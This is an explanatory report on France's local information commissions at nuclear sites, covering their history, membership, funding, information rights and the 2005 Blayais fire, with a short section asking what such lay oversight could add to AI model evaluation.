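# France's local information commissions at nuclear sites, and what lay oversight could add to AI evaluation

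## The French nuclear safety regime and how the commissions began

A local information commission (*commission locale d'information*, or CLI) is a consultative body that French law attaches to a nuclear site. Its members include local elected officials, environmental associations, trade unions and people with relevant professional knowledge. Commissions can question the site's operator and regulator, order studies from experts they choose, and give opinions, but they cannot make decisions about safety. France has 35 commissions, according to *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026), a chapter of the latest annual report by ASNR, the nuclear regulator. Commissions can be large, with a much smaller core of active members. *Local Liaison Committees and National Association of Local Liaison Committees* (Baudé, Gadbois and colleagues, 2009) reports about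 60 members at Golfech, in the south-west, and 120 at Nogent-sur-Seine, upstream of Paris.

Most of these people are lay members, who sit on the commission for reasons other than technical expertise in what it oversees. A mayor sits because voters elected her. A union delegate from the plant also counts as lay because he is there to represent employees, although he may know the machinery better than anyone else in the room. Members have only advisory power, so they may ask questions, study issues and give opinions but not authorise, forbid or punish.

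### Who decides what

The operator is the company or public agency that runs a nuclear site and is responsible for its safety. EDF, the state-owned electricity company, runs the power reactors. The fuel company Orano runs the reprocessing plant at La Hague, and public agencies run research centres and waste stores. Operators produce the first safety analysis of their own installations, and everyone else in the system works largely from the files they submit.

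The government and the regulator share the binding decisions, a division Parliament set out in the transparency act of 2006 (*Loi n° 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006*, published in the *Journal officiel*, the gazette of French laws). A government decree authorises the creation of an installation and, decades later, its dismantling. Ministers set the general safety rules and can suspend an installation that presents serious risks, after taking the regulator's opinion. The regulator authorises a new installation to start up, sets technical requirements for each site, inspects, and can order an operator to comply. At the end of 2025 it had 367 qualified inspectors. Since October 2021 it has also had a sanctions committee of four senior judges, who can fine an operator when the regulator's board refers a case to them.

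For its first eighteen years the regulator, then called the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), relied for much of its technical analysis on the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), a separate public body created in 2001 with its own researchers. At ASN's request, IRSN's experts assessed the operator's file and gave an opinion, and ASN then made the decision. An act of 2015 required IRSN to publish its opinions, and according to ASN's annual report for 2024, IRSN did so twice a month from March 2016. Anyone could then compare the experts' advice with the regulator's decision.

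The prefect represents the central state in a department, one of the hundred or so districts that make up France. In an accident, the prefect is responsible for measures to protect the population. The prefect also sends the minister an opinion on the outcome of the public inquiry into an application for a nuclear installation. Each department also has an elected assembly, the departmental council (*conseil général* until 2015), whose president sets up the commission.

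French reactor licences have no expiry date. The nearest equivalent is the ten-yearly review, in which the operator checks the reactor against the rules that apply to it and reassesses its safety in the light of newer knowledge. The reactor then shuts down for a long outage so that crews can carry out inspections and tests that are impossible while it runs. For a review at Fessenheim, in Alsace, in 2009, the local commission (CLIS de Fessenheim) asked its experts to follow the steam generators, the ageing of the reactor vessel, a hydraulic test of the main cooling circuit and a pressure test of the reactor building, according to its slide presentation *Mise en œuvre de la visite décennale 3 de la centrale nucléaire*. After the outage, the operator reports its conclusions and the regulator sets conditions for continued running.

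EDF built its reactors in near-identical series, so each reassessment starts with a "generic phase" covering a whole series, then moves on to the individual reactors. In April 2025, for instance, a standing group of experts gave the regulator its opinion on the generic phase of the fourth review of the 1,300-megawatt reactors.

The energy transition act, the Journal officiel's *LOI n° 2015-992 du 17 août 2015* (2015), sets a heavier procedure for any review after a reactor's 35th year. The operator's proposed measures must go through a public inquiry and then be authorised by the regulator. Five years after its review report, the operator must submit another on the condition of the equipment that matters for safety. In June 2026, 39 of France's 57 reactors had been running for more than forty years, according to *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence* (2026), a joint press release by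 ASNR (the regulator), HCTISN (a national forum on nuclear transparency) and ANCCLI (the national association of the commissions).

On 1 January 2025 ASN and IRSN merged to form the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR). Parliament had approved the merger in the *Loi du 21 mai 2024* (Journal officiel, 2024), with the stated purpose of meeting the demands of a revival of nuclear construction. The commissions' national association, ANCCLI (2024), had reservations about the bill. ASNR took over all of ASN's work and nearly all of IRSN's, and had 2,126 staff at the end of 2025. Five full-time commissioners head it, each for a single six-year term. The President of the Republic appoints three, and the presidents of the two chambers of Parliament appoint one each. The same organisation now carries out expert assessments and makes the decisions. ASNR still publishes its expert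 opinions under a procedure in its own internal rules, and outsiders who want to compare its advice with its decisions depend on that procedure more than before.

### From a protest to a statute

In 1974, in response to the oil crisis, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer decided on a large programme of nuclear power stations. National institutions hardly debated it. The argument took place around the proposed sites, and Baudé and colleagues report fierce opposition at some of them.

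Fessenheim, on the Rhine opposite Germany, was one of these. On 10 February 1977, with the first reactor about to start, seven people began a 24-day protest fast, remembered locally as the fast of Roggenhouse. Thousands marched that year in Strasbourg and Colmar, and 64 Alsatian municipalities passed anti-nuclear resolutions. The reactor still went critical on 7 March. On 6 May the president of the departmental council created a "monitoring commission" for the plant, although no law or regulation provided for one.

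The commission had twenty members: ten departmental councillors, the mayors of the five nearest communes and five representatives of environmental associations. The prefect, the state's regional industry directorate, the plant's director and the press had standing invitations. The commission was to help draw up practical advice in case of an incident and gather any information relevant to the safety of the population. Its president was to be told of any incident at the plant without delay, and it could call on experts of its own choosing. Much of what the commissions do today therefore dates from the start, including the right to choose their own experts, which the Fessenheim commission later used at three successive ten-yearly reviews.

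The Fessenheim commission says it was created because the council president wanted to answer the population's legitimate questions. According to Baudé and colleagues, the associations and local politicians had failed to stop the plant and got a tool for monitoring it instead. The two accounts are compatible, but the timing favours the second, because the commission was set up two months after the reactor started, when whether to run it was no longer under discussion. Neither source is neutral, since Baudé and colleagues worked in partnership with the commissions' national association and drew on case studies written by the commissions themselves.

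Other places copied the idea before the decade ended, including Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux on the Loire and Romans-sur-Isère, which has a fuel factory. In a circular (an instruction to officials) issued on 15 December 1981, Prime Minister Pierre Mauroy asked the prefects to encourage a commission at every important nuclear facility. The initiative remained with the departmental councils, which were not required to act. If a council set up a commission, elected representatives were to make up at least half of it, alongside associations, unions, business and farming organisations, and possibly academics. Each commission could otherwise choose its own rules. The government was then preparing the 1982 decentralisation laws, which moved responsibilities from the state to local authorities, and Mauroy asked the prefects to act in anticipation of them.

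Most councils with a site accepted the invitation, and by 2001 there were about thirty commissions. They differed a good deal in how they carried out the role. The operator and the regulator were their main sources of information, and Baudé and colleagues report that many members feared the commission was "just a cog in the machine", passing on other people's announcements. The commissions that avoided this learned to turn residents' worries into questions an engineer could answer, to keep asking until they got an answer, and to look for another source when they doubted it.

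In September 2000 the commissions' presidents founded a national association, ANCLI (ANCCLI since 2010), to represent them in Paris and abroad. Governments had long promised a law on nuclear transparency, and in 2005, when a vote was finally expected, the association published a white paper on the local governance of nuclear activities. ANCCLI (2017) credits that paper with getting the commissions' mission clearly defined in the act that followed. This is the association's own assessment, although the order of events is consistent with it.

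The act of 13 June 2006 made a commission compulsory at every site with a "basic nuclear installation", the legal category that covers power reactors, fuel plants, large laboratories and waste repositories. Until then, a department could do without a commission, and a council that had created one could let it lapse. The act also made the safety regulator an independent authority and created the High Committee for Transparency and Information on Nuclear Security (HCTISN), the national forum that co-signed the 2026 press release. Sites that serve national defence fell outside these provisions and have their own committees, of which ASN counted 34 in its report for 2023.

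Parliament expanded the commissions' rights in the 2015 energy transition act. The text in the Journal officiel requires each commission to hold at least one public meeting a year and allows it to take up any subject within its remit on its own initiative. The operator must arrange a visit to the installation if the commission's president asks for one, and the same applies after any event rated level 1 or above on the international nuclear event scale, once conditions are safe. The state must consult the commission on changes to the area's emergency plan. Commissions in departments on a national border must include members from the neighbouring country.

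In a final reorganisation, the Journal officiel's *Décret no 2019-190 du 14 mars 2019* (2019) moved the detailed rules from a separate 2008 decree into the Environment Code, where they remain. The French institutions describe this history as steady progress, and in their press release of June 2026 they say transparency grew from official communication into a right. That is a fair account of the commissions' rights to know and to speak, but none of the acts from 2006 to 2024 gave them any share in a decision.

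### The mission and its limits

The law gives each commission a general mission of *suivi*, *information* and *concertation* on nuclear safety, radiation protection and the site's effects on people and the environment. *Suivi* means monitoring incidents, discharges and ten-yearly reviews over the years. *Information* means informing residents through meetings, websites and newsletters. *Concertation* has no exact English equivalent. ASN's reports translate it as "consultation", though "dialogue" is equally close. It means that the parties discuss a matter together, but the discussion need not settle anything.

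At Gravelines, a six-reactor plant on the North Sea coast, for example, the commission asked for a floating barrier in the outer harbour to protect the plant's water intake if a ship spilled its cargo. It also asked for a wider zone for the automatic telephone alert that warns residents of an accident. *Les commissions locales d'information* (2025), an exhibition panel for the general public from the regulator, ASNR, cites both requests. They are sensible, practical requests that people living near a harbour might think of, and no rule obliged anyone to grant them.

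A commission cannot stop a reactor, delay a restart, attach a condition to an authorisation or fine an operator, and it has no inspectors. The 2015 act allows its members to visit a site, but only the regulator's inspectors and the experts who accompany them can enter as of right, so a commission member who wants to observe an inspection needs the operator's consent. By a majority vote in plenary session, a commission can formally refer a question to the regulator or to the ministers. It can also vote in plenary to undertake a study, whose results must be open to the public. The regulator, the state's local services and the operator may attend, speak and read all the papers, but they cannot vote.

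### AI evaluation

AI evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. An evaluator might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it still refuses to help with a weapon after a user has rephrased the request many times. The companies that build the models do much of this work themselves, and outside testing organisations and AI safety institutes do some of it. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models or develop methods for testing them, though their names vary (Britain's is now the AI Security Institute). Nearly everyone involved is a specialist, and people outside see little beyond what the companies and institutes decide to publish.

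Like AI evaluation today, French nuclear safety was a closed field of specialists when the Fessenheim commission first met. Laypeople have now sat on such commissions for almost fifty years without the power to make decisions. The two fields differ in important ways (an AI model has no surrounding villages, for example), but the French record can still show which of the commissions' powers uncovered things that the operator and the regulator had missed or withheld, and which led to little more than meetings. The question for AI is whether the powers that worked would give outsiders anything they now lack in the testing of models.

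## Who sits on a commission, who pays for it and who sets its agenda

The president of the departmental council appoints a commission's members in the same decision that creates it. The decree of March 2019 in the Journal officiel, now articles R. 125-50 to R. 125-76 of the Environment Code, sets minimum shares of seats and a minimum number of meetings. Within those limits the council president has wide discretion, and what a commission can do depends a good deal on how he or she uses it.

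### The seats

At least 40% of a commission's members must be elected officials. These can be deputies and senators from the department, regional and departmental councillors, or municipal councillors from the communes around the site, broadly those that its emergency plan covers. Environmental associations, trade unions and "qualified persons" must each make up at least 10% of the members. The union members can represent employees of the operator or of its contractors. Qualified persons are people who know about nuclear matters or communication, representatives of local business, and representatives of the professional bodies of doctors, pharmacists and other health workers.

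These minimums add up to 70%, and the council president decides how to distribute the other 30%. On a commission of 60 members, about the size of the one at Golfech, elected officials must have at least 24 seats and the other three categories at least six each. If the president gave officials the remaining 18 seats, they would hold 42. But the decree guarantees them only 40%, less than the half that the 1981 circular asked for.

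Each local council designates its own representatives. The decree has no such rule for environmental associations, so the council president decides which ones to appoint. An association that campaigns against the plant therefore depends for its seat on a politician who may well support it. The decree also has nothing on associations that turn down a seat or walk out, although a council president cannot reach the 10% minimum without willing ones. (At defence sites, which have separate committees, the state appoints the members.)

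In a department on a national border, each neighbouring state has at least three members on the commission: one for its local territories, one from an environmental association and one qualified person. That state's authorities choose them when the prefect asks. Haut-Rhin, where Fessenheim stands, borders both Germany and Switzerland, so its commission needs at least six such members.

Members serve terms of up to six years, and the council president can reappoint them. They are unpaid but can claim travel costs. Members who lose the position that qualified them for the seat must leave, and a successor serves out the term. Municipal elections can therefore remove several officials at once every six years, while a member from an association may stay for decades and come to know the site far better than the mayors do.

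The president of the commission must be one of the elected officials. According to ASN's annual report for 2018, this is either the president of the departmental council or an official from the department whom the council president designates.

The operator, the regulator, the state's local services and the regional health agency attend with a "consultative voice" but no vote. A commission can therefore question the operator face to face. But these attendees also have a right to the same papers as the members, so a commission cannot circulate a critical draft to its members without the operator receiving it too.

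### Meetings, agenda and votes

The commission's president calls the meetings and sets the agenda after consulting the bureau, a steering group that the president chairs. The bureau must include at least one member from each category. The commission must hold at least two plenary meetings a year, one of which can also serve as the compulsory public meeting.

If the commission has not met for two months, a quarter of its members can require a meeting on questions they specify, and the president must put those questions on the agenda. If it has not held a public meeting for nine months, a quarter of the members can require one within three months.

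In the 60-member example, it takes a quarter of the members, or 15 people, to force a meeting. The officials could do this alone with their 24 seats, but the environmental associations have only six. At their minimum shares, the associations, unions and qualified persons would have 18 seats between them, so they would need almost everyone in all three categories to agree. The plant's union delegates and the chamber of commerce are not natural allies of an anti-nuclear association, so the right to force a meeting is probably less useful to critics than it looks.

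The right to put items on the agenda is also only a right to discuss them. The plenary votes on studies and on formal referrals to the regulator or ministers, but the decree requires the president to propose them. A quarter of the members can put the ageing of a reactor vessel on the agenda, but the commission cannot vote on a study of it unless the president proposes one. The commission can also delegate both decisions to the bureau, which is faster but leaves them to fewer people.

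According to *Ma Cli*, ANCCLI's guide for new members, an individual member may ask questions, suggest presentations, and request site visits and independent second opinions. This role fits the rules above, since each of these is a request to someone else.

Each commission writes its remaining rules itself, including the quorum, the voting method and the notice period for meetings. A majority of its members must approve these rules in plenary. The commission must also publish an annual activity report.

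### A council service or an association

A commission can take one of two legal forms. In the more common one, it is a service of the departmental council. Council staff run it and prepare its budget under the authority of the council president. The commission approves the draft budget before the departmental council votes on it.

A commission that is not an association has no legal personality, so it cannot hold money, sign a contract or employ anyone in its own name. The Collectivité européenne d'Alsace's *Convention 2025 entre l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2025) gives the example of the Fessenheim commission. The Alsace authority, which has taken over from the departmental council, signs the commission's funding agreement with the regulator, receives the money and manages the budget. To join ANCCLI, a commission without legal personality also needs the council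 president to apply on its behalf, after a favourable vote in plenary.

A commission can instead become an association under the law of 1901, the ordinary legal form for French clubs and charities. The council president must propose the change, and an absolute majority of the members must agree. The association then adopts its own budget, and it can hire staff, accept donations and sell publications. Its general assembly makes the decisions that the plenary makes in other commissions. The regional audit chamber, which inspects local public accounts, can examine its books. About ten of the 35 commissions had this status in 2018, according to ASN.

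When a commission becomes an association, the council president still appoints its members from the same categories, and its president is still an elected official, but it gains more control over its money and staff. A council-run commission relies on the council for its secretary and budget, even when it has annoyed the council. An association also depends on council subsidies, but it can look for money elsewhere, and its employees answer to the association. When the commissions along the Loire met at Dampierre to discuss how to work better, relations with the departmental council were one of their three main themes.

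### The money

For the first 25 years the departments paid for the commissions, sometimes with help from other local authorities. In *énergie nucléaire*, a written question to the budget minister, the deputy Vanneste traced this arrangement to the Mauroy circular of 1981 and recalled its justification, which was that nuclear plants brought local authorities a good income through the business tax. The 2006 act made the state and the local authorities jointly responsible for the costs, with the regulator paying the state's part. When Parliament later abolished the business tax, the commissions worried about their funding.

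The state's contribution has grown slowly. In December 2011 another written question, Gille's *énergie nucléaire*, gave a total of €600,000 for 38 commissions. ANCCLI said at the time that a commission had €20,000 a year on average and needed €150,000 to work normally. The environment minister replied in March 2012 that the state's contribution would rise by nearly 70%, to €1 million. Six years later it was still about €1 million, including ANCCLI's own funding.

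*Financement des commissions locales d'informations* (Laisney, 2025) gives the latest figure, €1.3 million a year for the 35 commissions and ANCCLI together. Laisney, a left-wing deputy, calls this their budget, but his question is about state subsidies, so the figure is probably the state's part alone. ANCCLI's president still puts the need at €150,000 per commission, or about €5 million in all, the same figure as in 2011 although prices have risen since. ANCCLI has reason to aim high because it is asking on its members' behalf, but even half its figure would be well above what the state pays.

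Fessenheim's commission received €28,000 from the regulator for 2025, which would not pay a full-time professional for a year and leaves nothing for a commissioned study. Commissions also receive local support, but the national total is hard to calculate because much of this support consists of council staff and offices. The decree requires commissions set up as associations to put a value on such help in their budgets, but no equivalent rule covers council-run commissions.

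Most of the work therefore falls to part-time staff and volunteers. According to ASN's report for 2017, the local authority or the association can employ "special advisers" for a commission, generally part-time, and commissions with an adviser are clearly more proactive. This is plausible, since someone has to read the files and chase replies between meetings. But it is only the regulator's impression, and better-funded councils may have both more active commissions and more staff.

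The 2006 act offered a remedy by allowing commissions with legal personality to receive a share of the tax that operators pay on basic nuclear installations, on terms that a finance act would set. No finance act has set them. In 2012 the minister blamed the provision's complexity. ASN said in its 2018 report that it regularly suggested applying the provision. A deputy pointed out to the Assemblée nationale that it had still not been applied, although the tax had raised €576 million in 2017. At the commissions' national conference in December 2025, a speaker from the environmental federation FNE asked again when the state would apply it. In the proceedings that ASNR (2025) published, the regulator's two speakers replied about the regulator's own budget and did not address the tax.

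Complexity is a weak explanation, because the state already earmarks nuclear taxes for other purposes. The tax raised €557.67 million in 2025, according to ASNR, and that year Parliament assigned up to €240 million of the proceeds to the CEA, the public nuclear research agency, for a research reactor. Surtaxes on nuclear sites also pass money to some communes and local public bodies. ANCCLI's €5 million would be less than 1% of what the tax raised in 2025. The state reorganised these taxes from January 2026, and ASNR's summary of the new structure lists rates for research and waste storage, among other things, but none for the commissions.

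Applying the provision as it stands would also exclude most commissions, since council-run ones have no legal personality and would have to change form first. A deputy told the Assemblée nationale that, during the 2007–2012 legislature, the commissions had put their total need at €7 million and asked for the tax to cover all of it.

The regulator, ASNR, funds the commissions, whose job includes questioning it. One of its commissioners told the December conference that in 2025, for the first time, the commissions asked for more than the state had set aside. ASNR therefore has to turn down part of what they ask for. Nothing suggests that it has used grants to punish awkward questions, and its predecessor lobbied for the tax share, which would have made some commissions less dependent on it. But the commissions still depend on its grants, and more so when money is short.

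### How lay and how independent

The law does not require a commission to include anyone with nuclear expertise from outside the industry. The council president can fill the qualified persons' seats with a pharmacist, a chamber of commerce and a communications specialist, and then the only members who know the technology may be union delegates from the plant. In practice many commissions have more expertise than this, and ANCCLI has a group of scientists who help them. However, much of their training, though useful, comes from the regulator, ASNR, which is one of the two institutions they are supposed to question. In 2025, for example, ASNR ran training days on reactor safety for the commissions of Dampierre, Blayais and Golfech.

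Members do not always know their own powers. At the December 2025 conference, someone in the audience asked whether commissions could bring experts into their plenary or public meetings. The published proceedings include no reply from the speakers, but according to ANCCLI's guide, a commission may invite anyone it considers useful.

Lack of time limits the commissions' volunteers more than lack of knowledge. Many of them describe their work in ASNR's proceedings. At Penly, in Normandy, members themselves organised a three-day event for 700 school pupils, which a speaker said took a very large human effort. The Gravelines commission, which has a paid adviser, took an electric cargo tricycle to six markets to talk about iodine tablets (which protect the thyroid after an accident) and met about a hundred people, whose average age was between 60 and 70. Three workshops at Blayais drew six or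 seven participants in total. A member from Dampierre recalled full rooms at the first public meetings and said that people who live near a long-established site now show almost no interest.

The pool of volunteers is also ageing. Jean-Claude Delalonde was chairing ANCCLI by 2017 and still chaired it in 2026. In a joint statement in June 2026, ASNR, HCTISN and ANCCLI listed generational renewal among the challenges ahead.

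The most common political criticism is that elected officials dominate the commissions and that their communes depend on income from the plant. This dependence was practically built into the 1981 circular, which had local authorities pay for the commissions out of the income that the plants brought them. A speaker at the 2025 conference said that long-standing residents see the area mainly as a place to live, with jobs and resources. Another said that many people do not dare to oppose nuclear power for fear of being marginalized. A third complained that fewer and fewer speakers on the platform had any expertise other than "adoration" of nuclear power, which ANCCLI's moderator denied. These remarks from the floor are weak evidence of how officials vote, but a mayor whose budget depends on a reactor still has a conflict of interest and a reason not to look for grounds to close it.

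ANCCLI describes the commissions as "independent and pluralist", and the joint statement of 2026 calls them an indispensable trusted third party. That statement celebrates the 2006 act and was issued by three institutions that the act created or recognised, so the label is weak evidence by itself. The rules are better evidence. The operator does not appoint members or vote, and it contributes money only through general taxation. Associations are guaranteed seats, a place on the bureau and a chance to speak at a public meeting every year. Officials also have their own reasons to worry about safety. The emergency zone around power plants has grown from 10 to 20 kilometres, according to ANCCLI's guide. A mayor 18 kilometres away shares the risk of an accident but usually receives little of the plant's tax income.

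Officials held three-quarters of the seats on the Fessenheim commission when it started, yet it later hired its own experts for three successive ten-yearly reviews. A commission with a majority of officials can provide serious scrutiny, but whether it does depends on the officials' willingness, especially the president's.

The commissions' claim to pluralism holds up fairly well. Their claim to be independent of the operator also holds, although union members are paid by the plant or its contractors. They have a weaker claim to independence from the departmental council, which appoints their members and often employs their staff, and from the regulator, which pays the state's share of their funding.

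In March 2024, during the debate on merging ASN and IRSN, the deputies Stambach-Terrenoir, Abomangoli and colleagues (2024) tried to change the commissions' membership rules through *Amendement no CD275*. They proposed four colleges of equal size: elected officials, unions, environmental associations, and qualified persons together with the medical professions. The deputies belonged to La France insoumise, a left-wing party that wants France to give up nuclear power. They took as their model ANCCLI, whose 32 seats are already divided into four colleges, and objected that the law fixed no shares for the commissions (the percentages are only in the decree).

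Under the amendment, each college in a 60-member commission would have had 15 seats, the quarter needed to force a meeting, so the associations could have called one on their own. But the president would have kept control over studies and referrals, and local business would have lost its representatives. The deputies withdrew the amendment before a vote.

In February 2023, Fournier, Laernoes and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Amendement no CE191* that every commission be independently audited each year by a body that the government would designate by decree. They argued that commissions which work irregularly could harm both environmental democracy and nuclear safety, and that publicly funded bodies should accept evaluation. They withdrew the amendment before any discussion. Auditing 35 commissions every year would have been expensive relative to a state contribution of little more than €1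 million, unless the audits were very light. Less frequent audits might have addressed a fair concern, since the existing checks cover accounts and activity reports but not how well a commission does its job.

Delalonde raised the composition again when he closed the December 2025 conference, saying that perhaps it should change to bring in new people. He did not say which seats they would take.

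## The right to information from operators and regulators

A commission with a few tens of thousands of euros a year and a part-time adviser cannot find out much about a reactor by itself. It depends on what the operator and the regulator tell it, and before 2006 it had no statute it could invoke to get more. The act of June 2006 defined nuclear transparency as the measures that guarantee the public's right to reliable and accessible information, according to the consolidated text in the Journal officiel. The act gave some rights to everyone and others only to the commissions. These rules are now in articles L. 125-10 to L. 125-32 of the Environment Code.

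### What anyone may ask for

Anyone may ask the operator of a nuclear installation for the information it holds on the risks its activity poses to health and the environment, and on what it does to prevent or reduce them. The person need not live nearby or give a reason. Companies that transport radioactive substances above certain quantities must also provide this information. ASN's *L'information et l'association des publics*, a chapter of its report for 2024, points out that the right is unusually broad. The general right to environmental information in French law applies only to public authorities, but the nuclear rules extend it to operators, including commercial companies such as EDF.

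A public authority has one month to answer a request for environmental information, or two if the material is bulky or complex. Requests to nuclear operators fall under the same chapter of the code, so roughly the same timetable should apply.

An operator can refuse a request for information if disclosure would harm national defence, state security, public safety or the investigation of offences. It can also invoke business secrecy, which covers manufacturing processes, financial information and commercial or industrial strategy. But under the general rules, an authority must weigh the interest of disclosure before it refuses, and it cannot use business secrecy to withhold information on emissions into the environment. An operator would therefore find it much harder to withhold a measurement of its discharges into a river than the design of a pump.

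Anyone refused a document can ask the CADA, the independent authority on access to administrative documents, for an opinion. If the operator does not follow the opinion, the dispute can go to an administrative court. Until then, the operator decides what to withhold. The procedure can easily last longer than the event that prompted the request, so a local commission that asks for a document during a reactor outage might get it only after the restart.

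### What operators and the regulator publish unasked

Every operator must publish an annual report on its site. The report covers the measures taken against risks, the incidents and accidents the operator had to declare, the results of its discharge measurements, and the waste on the site. It must also explain how the operator limits the volume of waste and its effects on soil and water. The staff's health and safety committee reviews the report and can make recommendations, which the operator must annex, as EDF's *Installations nucléaires du site de Fessenheim 2025* (2026) explains. The report then goes to the commission and to HCTISN, the national transparency forum. The regulator must receive its copy within six months of the end of the year, under the 2019 decree in the Journal officiel.

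These reports are useful for comparing one year with another but less so for following an incident, since an event in January can take up to eighteen months to appear in one, and the operator chooses the wording.

Operators must also pay for regular information to people who live or work in the emergency zone. It describes the accidents that could happen, their possible consequences and what to do.

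The regulator also publishes documents on its website that a commission can use, including the letters it sends to operators after inspections, notices of significant events, and draft decisions. The public has at least 21 days to comment on a draft rule of general application and at least 15 days to comment on a draft decision about a single site. In 2024, ASN held 82 consultations on single-site decisions and answered 663 requests to its information centre, some of them for documents. The inspection letters are probably the best regular source for a volunteer, because inspectors write them and describe faults that the operator had no reason to advertise.

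### What only a commission receives

The 2006 act obliges the operator, the regulator and other state services to give a commission the documents and information it needs for its work. An earlier government bill, published by the Assemblée nationale, would have put the same duty on operators and state inspectors. But the 2006 act leaves open what a commission "needs", and the exceptions for defence and business secrecy apply to commissions as they do to everyone else.

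When a member of the public uses the right to ask the operator for information, the operator must tell the commission within eight days. It must also send the commission its answers. This lets the commission see what other people have asked.

The operator must inform the commission as soon as possible of any incident or accident that it has to declare to the regulator, whether or not it is nuclear. The act sets no deadline in hours and no minimum content for this notice, so a short telephone call could be enough.

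Fessenheim had no level 1 safety event from January 2022 through September 2024, so its commission never gained the right to a site visit that follows such an event. The president can still ask for an ordinary visit, but a commission has no special right to visit the scene of a level 0 event.

These rights go somewhat further than a citizen's, but they do not give members access to secrets. The decree requires a commission to inform the public regularly about what it receives from the operator, the regulator and the state. An operator must therefore expect any document it hands over to become public, so it has little reason to show a commission more than it would show a citizen who kept asking. Experts hired by a commission may see more if they accept confidentiality terms. The commission's own rules also govern how documents reach its members, so a document sent to the president does not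 automatically go to the others.

If an operator refuses a request, the commission can refer the matter to HCTISN, the regulator or the ministers. Going to court would be harder for the council-run commissions, which have no legal personality. A member of one of them might do better to repeat the request as a private citizen. ANCCLI has its own right to documents from the regulator and state services, but the decree does not extend that right to documents from operators.

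### The fire at Blayais

The Blayais plant is on the Gironde estuary, north of Bordeaux. At about 11 a.m. on 22 November 2005, less than seven months before Parliament passed the act, two of its transformers exploded and two others caught fire. The transformers contained pyranol, an insulating liquid based on PCBs, which are toxic chlorinated compounds. Burning pyranol can release dioxins. Baudé and colleagues base their account on a case study that the local commission helped to prepare.

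The operator told the commission's president that there was a fire, which was already obvious from the thick black smoke rising over the estuary. At about 3.40 p.m. the plant announced through the news agency AFP that the fire in the turbine hall was out, that the emergency plan was over and that there was no danger to the public or the environment. The commission's secretariat received this statement at 4 p.m. Neither the plant nor the regulator gave it any more detail.

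The next day the plant's health and safety committee, which includes staff representatives, sent the commission a union press release about working conditions in the hall. The release listed a 40-cubic-metre oil tank, 1,200 litres of pyranol, a hydrogen station and cable boxes at 24,000 volts, all in the same place. The commission decided to investigate.

One of its members worked for the departmental fire and rescue service and confirmed that the fire could have released dioxins. The commission also read up on the regulations, partly on the internet. A 1987 order had banned this type of transformer. Operators had until 2010 to replace existing ones, but could not repair or refurbish them. All the plants with 900-megawatt reactors still used them.

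The president then questioned the plant's managers about the credibility of their statement, and the commission asked the local authorities for their plan to dispose of PCBs. After no reply came, the president wrote formally on 1 December. The answer showed that there was no plan for managing the transformers up to 2010, and that the authorities' 2001 inventory of PCB sources had left out the Blayais plant.

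On 2 December the plant's manager, interviewed by the regional newspaper *Sud-Ouest* with four of the site's doctors present, acknowledged that pyranol transformers had burned but said that no dioxins had escaped. The headline accused people of scaremongering. The manager was more certain than the evidence allowed, because a laboratory in Italy was still working on a more detailed study, and its results did not come out for many more months.

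On 13 December the health and safety committee contacted the commission again to report that the operator intended to replace the burnt transformers with others of the same type, brought from the plants at Chinon and Tricastin. On 21 December the regulator wrote to the commission that it had refused the replacement because it would breach the 1987 order. The plant installed dry transformers instead, and the unit was running again by the end of the month.

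The case study says the commission's contribution is hard to estimate, but later credits its persistence with getting the operator to comply with the rules. The first, more cautious judgement is better, because the regulator had a clear legal ground for refusing the second-hand transformers and might have done so without any letter from the commission. The study also does not explain how the regulator learned of the operator's plan, and the staff committee could have told it directly. At most, the commission's questions made it harder for anyone to let the transformers through quietly.

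The commission has a stronger claim to the discovery about the inventory. It asked for a document, read it, and found a gap in the authorities' records. The case study mentions nobody else who had noticed the gap.

The 2006 act might not have changed what happened on the first day. The operator told the commission's president about the fire, and the act does not require it to list the chemicals involved. If the fire counted as level 1 on the international scale (the case study calls it a "level one fire"), members could now ask to visit the turbine hall afterwards. The commission would also have a legal right to documents on the transformers, but it would have to know they mattered before it could ask for them.

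### Help from inside the plant

The two decisive pieces of news at Blayais, the pyranol in the hall and the plan to replace like with like, came from the staff's health and safety committee. The commission made considerable use of both, but it had not obtained either through its right to ask questions.

Commissions have a regular link to such people through their union members. Baudé and colleagues consider these members particularly valuable because most of them work at the plant, can judge questions of regulation and safety, and see changes in staffing or organisation coming. Some have also sat on the health and safety committee. French companies have since merged these committees into a broader staff council, but a specialised health and safety commission remains and reviews the operator's annual report. The recommendations it annexes to the report are an obvious place for a local commission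 to look for problems.

Staff have their own interests in what they report, though. At Blayais the workers themselves were in danger, and publicity helped their case. A union has less reason to pass on something that might close the plant, and a contractor's temporary employee takes a greater risk by speaking than a permanent EDF employee. No rule requires a staff committee to write to a commission, so this source of information depends on people who know and trust each other.

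Some of these warnings now go to the regulator instead. After the discovery in 2016 of irregularities at Creusot Forge, a factory that makes large reactor components, the regulator, ASN, strengthened its work against fraud and set up a secure online form for whistleblowers. It received 74 reports in 2024, 46 through the form, and it protects the identity of the people who send them. The commissions' rules contain nothing similar. Reporting to the regulator is usually better for the informant, because the regulator has inspectors and can order an operator to act. But a commission then learns of the problem only if the regulator decides to publish it.

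### Questions and answers at Fessenheim

Fessenheim stopped producing electricity in 2020, and its commission now follows the dismantling. Less is at stake there than at a running plant, but the commission's minutes are detailed enough to show how the right to information works in an ordinary meeting.

On 13 October 2023 EDF presented its safety report for the dismantling, a document of more than 900 pages with about 800 pages of annexes. CLIS de Fessenheim's *Compte-rendu de la CLIS du 13 octobre 2023* (2024) summarises the worst case that EDF studied, in which an earthquake brings down the turbine hall and sets fire to all the waste packages in it. EDF estimated that an adult 500 metres away would receive a dose of just under 1 millisievert. The authorities would have to protect the population at 10 millisieverts.

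Three questions followed. Barthe, a member of an environmental association, asked about the radioactive parts at the bottom of the pools. Another, Ledergerber, asked whether the report ranked internal risks above external ones. A third participant asked about the delay between the dismantling decree and its entry into force. EDF answered all three on the spot. According to the minutes, nobody challenged the assumptions behind the earthquake scenario, which is unsurprising given 1,700 pages and only one presentation.

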